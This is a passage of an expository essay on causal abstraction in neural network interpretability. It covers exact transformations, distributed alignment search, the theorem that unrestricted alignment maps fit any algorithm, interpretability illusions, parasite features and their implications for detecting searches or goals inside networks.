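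Counting only the combinations that occur in the data does not help either. Suppose the context bit always equals the cheese's side. Then D and N are always equal, so two of their four combinations never occur, while a is −√2 or √2 and b is always zero. The rotated basis now looks better, with a single goal-directed unit, a, that scores 0.69. But half of what a measures is N, which still has no effect on the outcome.

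## Theorems on translating a network into a high-level model

The unit a in the last example mixes a variable that affects the outcome with one that doesn't. Medical researchers once had trouble with a similar mixture, total cholesterol. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) use this case to explain when a variable built from others has a well-defined causal effect.

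Researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered their total cholesterol. Some found that higher cholesterol led to more heart disease, while others found that it led to less. The current consensus is that blood contains two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a risk score equals LDL minus HDL. A diet that produces 150 units of LDL and 50 of HDL gives a score of 100, while one that produces 50 of LDL and 150 of HDL gives a score of −100. Total cholesterol is 200 in both cases, so setting it to 200 has no single effect on the risk score.

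*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a general rule from this case. A high-level variable is a good choice if every low-level way of setting it has the same effect. Whether a variable is a good choice depends on the question, since total cholesterol would be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total.

### Exact transformations

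Rubenstein and colleagues turn the idea into a definition that compares a low-level model with a high-level one. A function τ translates each low-level state into a high-level state, and a function ω translates each allowed low-level intervention i into a high-level intervention ω(i). The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed i,

τ[P_low(do(i))] = P_high(do(ω(i)))

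Here P_low(do(i)) is the distribution of low-level states after the intervention, and τ[…] is the distribution we get by translating each of those states. Intervening and then translating the result must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the high-level model. Total cholesterol fails because both diets translate into "set the total to 200", for which the high-level model can make only one prediction.

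The definition places two further conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so that it can be carried out. And if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation. Suppose X₁ is always 1 and the high-level variable is the sum X₁ + X₂. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second intervention extends the first, but its translation, "set the sum to 0", contradicts the first's translation, "set the sum to 1".

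Some summaries of a detailed model are exact transformations of it. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a layer of variables W that feeds linearly into a layer Z. If every W has the same total effect on the Zs, the averages of the two layers form an exact transformation. Raising the average of W by a given amount then has the same effect on the average of Z, whichever Ws the experimenter raises. But the result requires interventions that set a whole layer at a time. If only one W is fixed, the average can still vary with the others, so no high-level intervention corresponds to fixing that W alone.

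Whether a high-level model is exact therefore depends on which interventions we allow. A system can also have many exact transformations, and Rubenstein and colleagues say they have no criterion for choosing among them.

### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations can connect models that differ in important ways. One reason is that some probability distributions can hide a causal link. Suppose D is 1 if two bits, S and C, differ and 0 if they match, and C is a fair coin toss outside the experimenter's control. Whatever value we give S, D is 1 half of the time. A high-level model in which D is a fair coin toss unconnected to S reproduces all these distributions, so it counts as an exact transformation. Yet if C is held fixed, flipping S always flips D. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar case, in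 which the high-level model remains an exact transformation after one of its causal relationships is removed.

Beckers and Halpern first tighten the definition by requiring a uniform transformation. According to *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022), this means the two models must agree for any distribution over the exogenous variables. The coin example fails this requirement because D equals S when C is always 0.

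The other weakness is that a modeller can choose ω separately from τ, and a clever choice can hide differences between the interventions. In what Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction, τ determines ω. A low-level intervention translates into "set V to v" only if the low-level states still possible after it translate into exactly the high-level states in which V equals v. Fixing LDL at 150 and HDL at 50 makes the total 200, so it translates into "set the total to 200". Fixing LDL alone has no translation because it leaves the total undetermined.

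A strong abstraction must also allow every intervention on the high-level variables, not just a convenient selection. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this the "vanilla" case of causal abstraction.

The strictest definition is constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern expect to be the most useful in practice. It is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables fall into separate groups, and each group determines one high-level variable. In their example, 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and the members of a group respond alike to two campaign advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's total and the winner. This model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if experimenters can change only the advertisements. If they could also change individual votes, it would be unclear which high-level intervention corresponds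 to "make voter 3 vote yes".

In a neural network, a constructive abstraction requires each high-level variable to have its own set of neurons.

### What an agent test needs from its variables

The LessWrong post's definitions grew out of *Discovering Agents*. The post's author wanted to detect agents inside a larger system and noticed that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm starts from variables that already summarize that system conveniently. In a real actor-critic system, for example, one starts with the computation graph of the whole training history, in which no node is labeled "critic".

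The post therefore proposes requiring that the causal model given to the algorithm be an exact transformation of the "underlying raw computational graph". When the algorithm evaluates a change to the critic's estimate, some edit to the weights or activations must produce that change. If several edits produce it, they must all lead to the same high-level result.

As the post acknowledges, this only moves the question to the low-level model, which we also need to trust. That is less of a worry for a neural network than in medicine, because the network's computation graph is the program itself, not a theory about it.

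The requirement excludes variables like total cholesterol, but it does little to settle the choice of basis. In the earlier example, the layer has units D and N, and its rotated version has units a and b. If the only allowed low-level interventions fix neurons at constant values, "set a to √2 and leave b alone" has no counterpart, because it moves D and N to values that depend on the input. The rotated units then fail the requirement, but only because we decided in advance that experimenters can set only neurons. In practice, a researcher can overwrite a layer with any function of its current values. If we allow such interventions, the rotated model is as faithful to the network as the original, yet applying MEG gives one goal-directed unit in one model and two in the other.

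### Alignment maps and distributed alignment search

Constructive abstraction is too strict if networks spread their variables over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues relaxed it by allowing a change of coordinates first. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise.

Each layer has an alignment map, an invertible function φ that turns the layer's activations h into the same number of new coordinates. Each variable of a hypothesized algorithm gets a separate block of these coordinates, and some coordinates are left over. The algorithm is a distributed abstraction of the network if it is a strong abstraction and each block determines the value of its variable.

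An intervention on a variable is then an interchange intervention in the new coordinates. The researcher copies the variable's block from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base) and converts the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with the variable's block taken from φ(h_source))

The network then continues from h′. In practice, researchers use only values that the network can produce on some input, perhaps after other interventions of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues call a distributed abstraction "input-restricted" if it needs to hold only for these values.

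Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find φ. The researcher first chooses how large each block is and which variable it belongs to. The algorithm's output serves as the correct answer for each intervention, and gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network give the same answer, while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of held-out interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Researchers take a high IIA as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

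The kind of function allowed for φ amounts to an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues compare three kinds. The examples in the last column use the first section's toy network, in which a₁ = x + y and a₂ = y − x.

| Alignment map | Assumption about encoding | Variable it can isolate in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no change of coordinates) | Each variable has its own neurons | The difference y − x |
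| Rotation (any orthogonal matrix) | Each variable occupies a linear subspace | The separate scores x and y |
| Nonlinear invertible function | A variable may be encoded in any way | The worth of the better option |

We can get the value of the better option with φ(a₁, a₂) = (a₁ + |a₂|, a₂). The first coordinate is twice the larger of x and y, and φ is invertible because subtracting |a₂| from that coordinate recovers a₁.

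The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear, so allowing any invertible function may seem the safest way to avoid missing anything.

### Any algorithm fits any network that solves the task

Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the test empty. If φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

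- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for strings of text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, each possible output is reachable through some setting of the activations, without a tie for first place.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
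- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in language models whose last layer is too narrow to make every word the top choice, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Only countably many activation vectors can arise in a layer before anyone intervenes on it, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can give each vector a different value on every new coordinate. Any one new coordinate then identifies the whole vector and the input, which is enough to compute any variable of the algorithm, if necessary with an enormous look-up table.

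Suppose a researcher copies one coordinate from a source input to a base input. The copied coordinate identifies the source and the remaining coordinates still identify the base. This combination never occurs in normal operation, so φ⁻¹ can be defined freely on it. The combination determines what the algorithm would output after the same intervention, so the proof defines φ⁻¹ to return an unused activation vector from which the network gives that output. Such a vector is always available because each output has uncountably many of them and there are only countably many combinations.

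The inverse map thus contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to preserve information about its input and be able to produce each output. The proof does not require it to compute the algorithm's intermediate steps.

### Alignments with random networks

A function that exists might still be impossible to find with DAS, so Sutter and colleagues also tested how well maps perform after training. Their nonlinear maps were reversible residual networks, which are neural networks designed to be exactly invertible.

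In the first task, hierarchical equality, the network receives four vectors and must output whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained small multilayer perceptrons (plain feedforward networks), with three layers of 16 neurons, to over 99% accuracy. One candidate algorithm computes both equalities and then compares them. With rotations, its IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which a researcher might take as evidence of where the network stores the two equalities. With nonlinear maps, its IIA was close to the maximum in every layer.

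They then tried the same algorithm on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most complex maps still achieved over 80% IIA on interventions they weren't trained on, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The second task used language models from the Pythia suite, which includes copies saved at many stages of training. For example, the model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm records in a single inner variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. Of the four model sizes, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the nonlinear maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialized models of every size, from 31 million parameters up. The two smallest models scored lower after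 training than with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but the most complex map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

Random networks don't solve the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption. The experiments show that the problem also arises in cases the theorem doesn't cover. Since a map can score perfectly on a network that has learned nothing, a perfect score from the same kind of map on a trained network is hard to interpret as evidence of what that network has learned.

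A third algorithm for the equality task, which stores the first vector and does everything else in the last step, reached only about 50% IIA with all three kinds of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data from 1,280,000 interventions to 1,000, the nonlinear map fitted over 99% of them. They conclude that the map the theorem describes was probably too complex for their reversible networks to learn on the full data. The theorem does not guarantee that DAS can learn an alignment map or that the map will work on new inputs.

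With rotations, IIA closely matches the model's accuracy, which might suggest that this network encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. In some cases rotations gave an IIA above the model's accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. A search restricted to rotations can miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, while an unrestricted search can find any variable one looks for. Penalizing complex maps is a compromise, but there is no agreed rate for trading complexity against accuracy. Restricting the search to linear maps also doesn't prevent every false finding.

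### Finding a search in a reflex

Sutter and colleagues did not test any algorithm with a search or a utility variable. But their theorem places no condition on what the algorithm's variables stand for, so it has a direct implication for research on mesa-optimizers. The implication below is an inference from the theorem, not a published result.

Suppose a network always makes the correct move in a maze. One algorithm lists the possible moves, scores each with a utility function and outputs the best. Another looks up the correct move in a table. If the network is large enough and meets the other assumptions, both algorithms align with it perfectly. The same applies to different utility functions that recommend the same moves. In Hubinger and colleagues' training mazes, for example, a researcher with unrestricted alignment maps could find either "reach a door" or "reach something red" in the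 activations.

The maps in the proof are very complicated, but a small constructed example suggests that simpler maps can also produce a false search. In the layer from the previous section, D equals the cheese's side S, and N equals an irrelevant bit of context C. Both are −1 for left and +1 for right. Suppose that the network is a pure reflex that outputs "right" if D is above zero and "left" otherwise, and does not use N.

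Now consider an algorithm that searches:

1. It takes the side named by C as its candidate.
2. It evaluates the candidate with v = S × C, which is +1 if the cheese is there and −1 if it isn't.
3. It goes to the candidate side if v is +1 and to the other side if v is −1.

The algorithm always reaches the cheese, because v × C = S × C × C = S. A simple alignment map finds the evaluation v in the network:

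φ(D, N) = (D × sign(N), N)

Here sign(N) is −1 if N is negative and +1 otherwise. The first new coordinate is v and the second is the candidate. The map is its own inverse because applying it twice multiplies D by sign(N)², which is 1.

In one base input, the cheese and the candidate are both on the left, so the layer holds (−1, −1) and v is +1. In the source input, the cheese is also on the left but the candidate is on the right, so the layer holds (−1, +1) and v is −1. The network outputs "left" for both. If we copy v from the source to the base, the new coordinates become (−1, −1). φ⁻¹ converts these to D = +1 and N = −1, so the network outputs "right". The algorithm's output is also "right", because the candidate is on the left and the evaluation is bad. The two agree for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so IIA is 100%.

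The intervention combines two runs that both went left and produces a move to the right, just as a search would. This doesn't show that the network evaluates options, because φ⁻¹ did the multiplication that turned the evaluation into a move. We could delete N from the network without changing any of its outputs, and the supposed search would then have no candidate to evaluate.

Rotations cannot reproduce this result. If we copy the component along a direction at an angle θ to the D axis, the base run then has D = −1 + sin 2θ, which is never above zero, so the network still goes left. It also goes left if we copy the whole layer, because D is −1 in both runs.

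This is consistent with Jørgensen and colleagues' proof that non-trivial agency can't emerge at a higher level of abstraction. Their result concerns whether behaviour adapts when other mechanisms change. The alignment map doesn't alter the network's normal behaviour, only the steps that we describe as lying between input and output. So it can't create that kind of adaptation, but it can create the appearance of a search, and the definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on search.

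### More than one correct algorithm

Restricting φ to rotations blocks this particular false search, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces of a network. Neither the algorithm nor its location is therefore identifiable from the alignment alone.

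The two descriptions of the toy network in the first section illustrate the first half of this result. The reflex, which checks the sign of a₂, aligns with the network under the identity map, and the smallest possible search, which compares x with y, aligns under a rotation. Both have an IIA of 100%, so this measure does not distinguish between them.

These two algorithms are so similar that we might call them one algorithm in two notations. Whether we can say the same of larger algorithms depends on how much they differ. A planner that compares long sequences of moves and a table of memorized moves are different algorithms, even if they choose the same move on every input.

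Philosophers have long discussed a more general form of the problem. Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a simple abstract computer with a fixed number of states) if we can freely choose which physical states stand for which states of the machine. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by Geiger and colleagues, cites Sutter and colleagues and the philosophical literature on triviality arguments like Putnam's. It replies that an account of what a network computes should generalize, meaning that it should help predict what the network does in new cases.

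This is a good objection to the map in the proof. To build that map, we have to know in advance what the algorithm outputs after every intervention, so the map can't predict anything. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalization should matter, and one of their experiments supports this. In their main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested on entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. For the fully trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the rotation still did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which testing on new sentences alone had not done.

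However, the experiment used only one algorithm, so it does not show that generalization can identify which of several algorithms a trained network uses. Generalization can't do this in the mouse example, because the map under which the reflex counts as a search is a single short formula. A researcher who worked out the formula from some of the inputs would find that it held for all the others. Ruling out that search requires a restriction on the map or evidence about which units the network reads.

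## Experiments in which a subspace search finds a variable the network does not use

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which rules out formulas like the one that made a reflex look like a search. But a linear subspace search can still return a variable that the network doesn't use. It needs only one direction that varies with the input and another that affects the output, and the two may be unrelated.

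### Patching along a mix of two directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied the simplest kind of linear intervention, which copies the component along a single direction v from a source run into a base run:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

This patch can change the output only if the two runs differ along v and moving the activations along v can affect the output. A direction can meet the first condition because of one component and the second because of another. Makelov and colleagues combine a disconnected direction, along which the activations differ between runs but which no later part of the network uses, with a dormant direction, along which the activations hardly vary between runs but would affect the output if they did.

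Their toy network copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer holds (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. So h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries x to the output. Suppose we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to each. The layer becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 5. The patch gives the same output as copying h₃ would, even though h₁ and h₂ normally contribute nothing to the output.

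Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this record to output the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for the record in the hidden layer of layer 8's MLP (the feedforward part of a transformer block), which the earlier research had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after layer 8. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected.

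| Patch | Fall in the model's preference for the correct name | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
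| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The preference is the difference between the scores (logits) the model gives the two names. A fall of more than 100% means the average patch reverses the preference. No direction in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues used the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read.

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and copying the whole hidden layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, DAS still found a direction, and its effect was stronger. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual direction faithfully represents the name's position and that the MLP direction is an "interpretability illusion". They expect such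 illusions in most MLPs that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream, and recommend searching the residual stream itself.

### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They point out that the activations a network produces usually vary along disconnected directions too, so even a faithful direction may have a part that doesn't affect the output. Their example is h₃, a direction in the toy network that Makelov and colleagues consider clearly faithful. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch with the second part alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ seems to fail the test as well.

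This result depends on whether the second part is rescaled to length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it, because they patch along the subspace it spans, but Wu and colleagues did not. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network it removes the discrepancy. The patched layer is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The mixed direction also passes the rescaled test, because both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5 once the disconnected part is removed. So the specific claim about h₃ fails, but the broader criticism still holds, since the test does not distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one in the example that introduced the distinction.

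The distinction itself depends on the choice of axes, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we describe the toy layer with these three perpendicular axes:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2, along which the layer has the value x/√2
- (1, −1, 2)/√6, along which it has the value 3x/√6
- (1, −1, −1)/√3, along which it is always zero

The output is √2 times the first coordinate minus √3 times the third. In this basis, the direction called illusory carries the signal, the second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. The old h₃ is now a mix of the disconnected and dormant axes. So in the toy network, whether either direction counts as an illusion depends on the choice of basis.

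Makelov and colleagues reply that GPT-2 is different, because a similar change of axes there would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components, such as the residual stream. Attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs, so they consider such mixtures poor units. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the architecture's own components are the right boundaries.

Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and the MLP patch switches only 4.2% of the answers. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. The preference for the correct name can also fall by half without changing behaviour, for example if the probability of that name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. The model normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and several components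 often contribute to one signal, so they argue that three components with an effect this large would reliably switch the answer.

Their second experiment, on factual recall, is weaker evidence. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that many directions could change the model's answer in this way without revealing anything about how it recalls facts.

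The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 Small, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Probably the best evidence that the MLP direction is spurious is that DAS also succeeds with random weights. The direction's larger effect than the whole layer is not enough by itself to show this. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than its whole layer.

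### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a more general problem that does not depend on disconnected directions. Their group includes everyone who proved the theorem on unrestricted maps. They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that gets English verbs right, in which a direction in one layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron to that layer that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and give it no outgoing weights. The model behaves exactly as before, but a linear alignment map can join the new neuron to the verb direction. Gender then appears to control the verb, as if the model's rule were "the man is" but "the woman are".

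A subspace search can find an unused variable in a real model without an added neuron, because real models often already have directions that separate inputs by features irrelevant to the task. A discriminative direction is one along which the activation is above a threshold δ_disc for every input with some feature and below −δ_disc for every input without it. A steering direction is one along which an activation above a threshold δ_steer produces one behaviour in the output and an activation below −δ_steer produces another. A parasite feature is a variable that a search finds by combining a discriminative direction with a causally unrelated steering direction.

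Both directions can be in use. The model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the verb direction is active in ordinary sentences. Makelov and colleagues' illusions are the special case in which the first direction is disconnected and the second is dormant.

To see how a map joins the two, let d be the activation along the discriminative direction and s the activation along the steering direction, and suppose the directions are perpendicular. A simple linear map is

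φ(d, s) = (d, s − kd)

Its inverse adds kd back to the second coordinate. If a researcher copies the first coordinate from a source run into a base run and converts back, the steering activation becomes

s_base + k(d_source − d_base)

The network itself has no link between d and s. The map supplies one, and k sets its strength.

The value of k has to be large enough for a copied feature to change the behaviour, but small enough for copying between two inputs of the same class to leave it alone. Three quantities determine whether this is possible:

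- ε_gap is the smallest distance between the size of any normal steering activation and the threshold δ_steer.
- ε_max is the size of the largest normal steering activation.
- ε_spread is the largest difference in d between two inputs of the same class.

Inputs of different classes differ by more than 2δ_disc along the discriminative direction, and s may have to move by as much as ε_max + δ_steer to cross the threshold. Inputs of the same class differ by at most ε_spread, and s must then move by less than ε_gap. So k has to satisfy

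(ε_max + δ_steer) / 2δ_disc < k < ε_gap / ε_spread

Sutter and colleagues' theorem assumes that a steering direction exists, that a discriminative direction exists, and that the right-hand side of this inequality is larger than the left-hand side, which also requires that the two directions not be parallel. Under these assumptions, some invertible linear map aligns the network with an algorithm that computes the feature and uses it to set the behaviour.

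The discriminative and steering directions do not have to be perpendicular. If ψ_D and ψ_S are unit vectors in these directions and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, the map reads along ψ_D and writes along (1 − λρ)ψ_D + λψ_S. The strength k is then ρ + λ(1 − ρ²), and λ can be chosen to give any k in the required range. The proof fills in the rest of the matrix to make it invertible, and this choice does not affect the intervention.

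As a made-up example, suppose d is between 1.1 and 1.3 for inputs with the feature and between −1.3 and −1.1 for the others, so we can take δ_disc = 1. Suppose also that s is normally between −1 and 1, and that δ_steer = 3. Then ε_spread is 0.2, ε_gap is 2 and ε_max is 1, so any k between 2 and 10 works. With k = 3, copying within a class moves s by at most 0.6, so s stays below the threshold. Copying between classes moves it by at least 6.6, which takes it past the threshold from anywhere in its normal range.

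The theorem also requires the network to give the algorithm's answer on every ordinary input, a condition that Sutter and colleagues do not list. It is needed because copying a value from a run into the same run changes nothing. A model that adds correctly meets this condition for a correct addition algorithm. A model that writes "the woman is" fails it for the gender algorithm, so no map can make that algorithm fit exactly. In that case, an experiment can show at most that the interventions push the verb in the intended direction.

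A search over rotations can also find a variable the network does not use, but only under stricter conditions. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't amplify a small difference in d into a large change in s. Sutter and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for rotations that requires δ_disc to be larger than ε_max + δ_steer, and each class to be compact along both directions. The made-up example fails the first condition, because δ_disc is 1 and ε_max + δ_steer is 4.

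### Gender and verbs, carries and sums

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find parasite features in real models. Each map rotates the whole layer and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The intervention copies the first coordinate.

The first experiment tested the gender rule in Pythia-1b, using sentences with singular subjects. Each map was trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new pairs. Copying the variable from a sentence with a feminine subject was supposed to make plural verbs more likely, and copying it from one with a masculine subject was supposed to make them less likely. The interventions had strong effects in many layers, especially layer 4, while plain rotations had weaker effects. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8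 for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of about 12, which may mean that rotations find parasites there too.

This parasite is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would propose that gender controls English verbs. The second experiment used a more plausible hypothesis from an interpretability benchmark, that when Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it stores a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

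Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible maps found it, with the best results in layer 20. The flexible maps were trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 new ones. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model does store a carry and that rotations had been too restrictive to find it.

Sutter and colleagues then trained maps for absurd versions of the same rule, in which the carry changes the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The map for every version worked on at least 96.6% of tests. Llama is very unlikely to contain a separate mechanism by which a carry adds 7. If the method succeeds for rules that the model almost certainly doesn't follow, its success for the sensible rule is weak evidence that the model follows that one.

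They also mapped the whole plane formed by the first two coordinates. For each point, they moved a random test prompt's activations there and recorded how the output changed. In both experiments, the ordinary prompts formed two clusters along one diagonal, where the output hardly changed. The regions where the output did change lay on either side, along the other diagonal. The path from one cluster to the other therefore runs alongside the boundary between the two behaviours without crossing it.

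For comparison, they mapped a variable that Pythia-1b should use, the grammatical number of the subject, which controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The cluster of singular subjects lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and the cluster of plural subjects lay in the region where it produces plural verbs. Moving from one cluster to the other changed the verb.

Sutter and colleagues emphasize that the two diagonals are perpendicular in the parasitic cases. The positions of the clusters matter more, because the maps stretch the plane, which changes angles but not whether a cluster lies inside an output region. The carry landscape also implies that copying both coordinates together would leave the answer nearly unchanged, whereas copying only the first changes it by ten. Similarly, copying the whole MLP layer in GPT-2 did not produce the effect that copying one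 direction did.

The final check was to remove the plane from Llama's activations in layer 20 and let the model continue. Accuracy on two-digit addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. Removing random planes instead gave an average of 99.12% over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13 points. If the model relied on this plane for its carries, removing it should have caused errors in many of the sums that need a carry.

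This is strong evidence that the model does not need the variable, but it doesn't prove that the model never uses it. McGrath and colleagues observed that later layers can compensate for missing information, and the model may store the carry in more than one place. The drop is also slightly larger than for typical random planes, so the plane may contribute a little. Sutter and colleagues note that Llama might still represent the carry nonlinearly, so the experiment is evidence against this particular variable but not against the hypothesis that the model carries.

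They could not run a similar check on the gender variable, because the model does not follow the gender rule. The argument there relies on gender and verb number being unrelated in English. Sutter and colleagues regard this as one of two sufficient signs that a pair of directions is causally unrelated. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary that the steering direction sets. They do not define "causally unrelated" exactly. The theorem therefore shows that joined directions can pass the test, but a researcher needs other evidence to show that a particular pair is spurious.

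Testing on new inputs does not solve the problem. In another experiment, Llama read short reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. The maps had to make the topic control the judgement, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On reviews made entirely of words absent from training, interventions that changed the topic still made the intended judgement about 37 times as likely relative to the other one. Such tests had helped expose the alignments with random networks, but here the discriminative and steering directions are real properties of the trained model, and both apply to new words.

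### Activations the network never produces

These interventions can put a layer into a state that it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius r. If we combine the first coordinate of a point on the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of a point on its top edge, the result is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Enough such combinations will also produce a point outside almost any other shape, except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured a shift away from the natural distribution for three common methods, including one based on SAEs and a variant of DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model.

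Such a shift is harmless if the rest of the network does not use its direction, because the output stays the same. But the shift can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is normally inactive on the inputs in question.

One of their examples is a small network with three ReLU units that assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero. When they add the average difference between the classes to a class B input, the network switches to class A, as a researcher would hope. But only the third unit makes the total positive, and it outputs zero for every natural input of either class. When they move the altered state back to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, the network no longer switches to class A.

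A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed if a researcher tests only low context values. In an extension of this example, the altered state gives the expected answer when the context value is below 0.75 and a third, wrong answer above that. Natural inputs do not produce the third answer until the context value reaches 1.

Grant and colleagues propose training alignment maps with an extra penalty that keeps altered states close to natural states with the same variable values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering IIA. In a simulated task, the penalty reduced the shift along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007 on their distance measure, and the maps worked better on classes they had not been trained on. But they stress that a smaller shift lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it, and they have no general method for telling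 harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that it is hard to solve because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

Parasite features would be particularly hard to detect by looking for unnatural states because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, an intervention may produce a state that the model reaches naturally from other inputs. For example, pushing a sentence about a woman into the plural region may produce a state like the model's normal one for a sentence about several women. Checking the size of the change doesn't settle the matter either, since according to *Whose Effect Is It?*, an intervention along a single direction can activate a dormant pathway even though its change is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

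### An apparent goal variable

None of these experiments included an agent test, so it remains untested whether a parasite feature could produce a false agent in a real network, though a small constructed example shows how it might.

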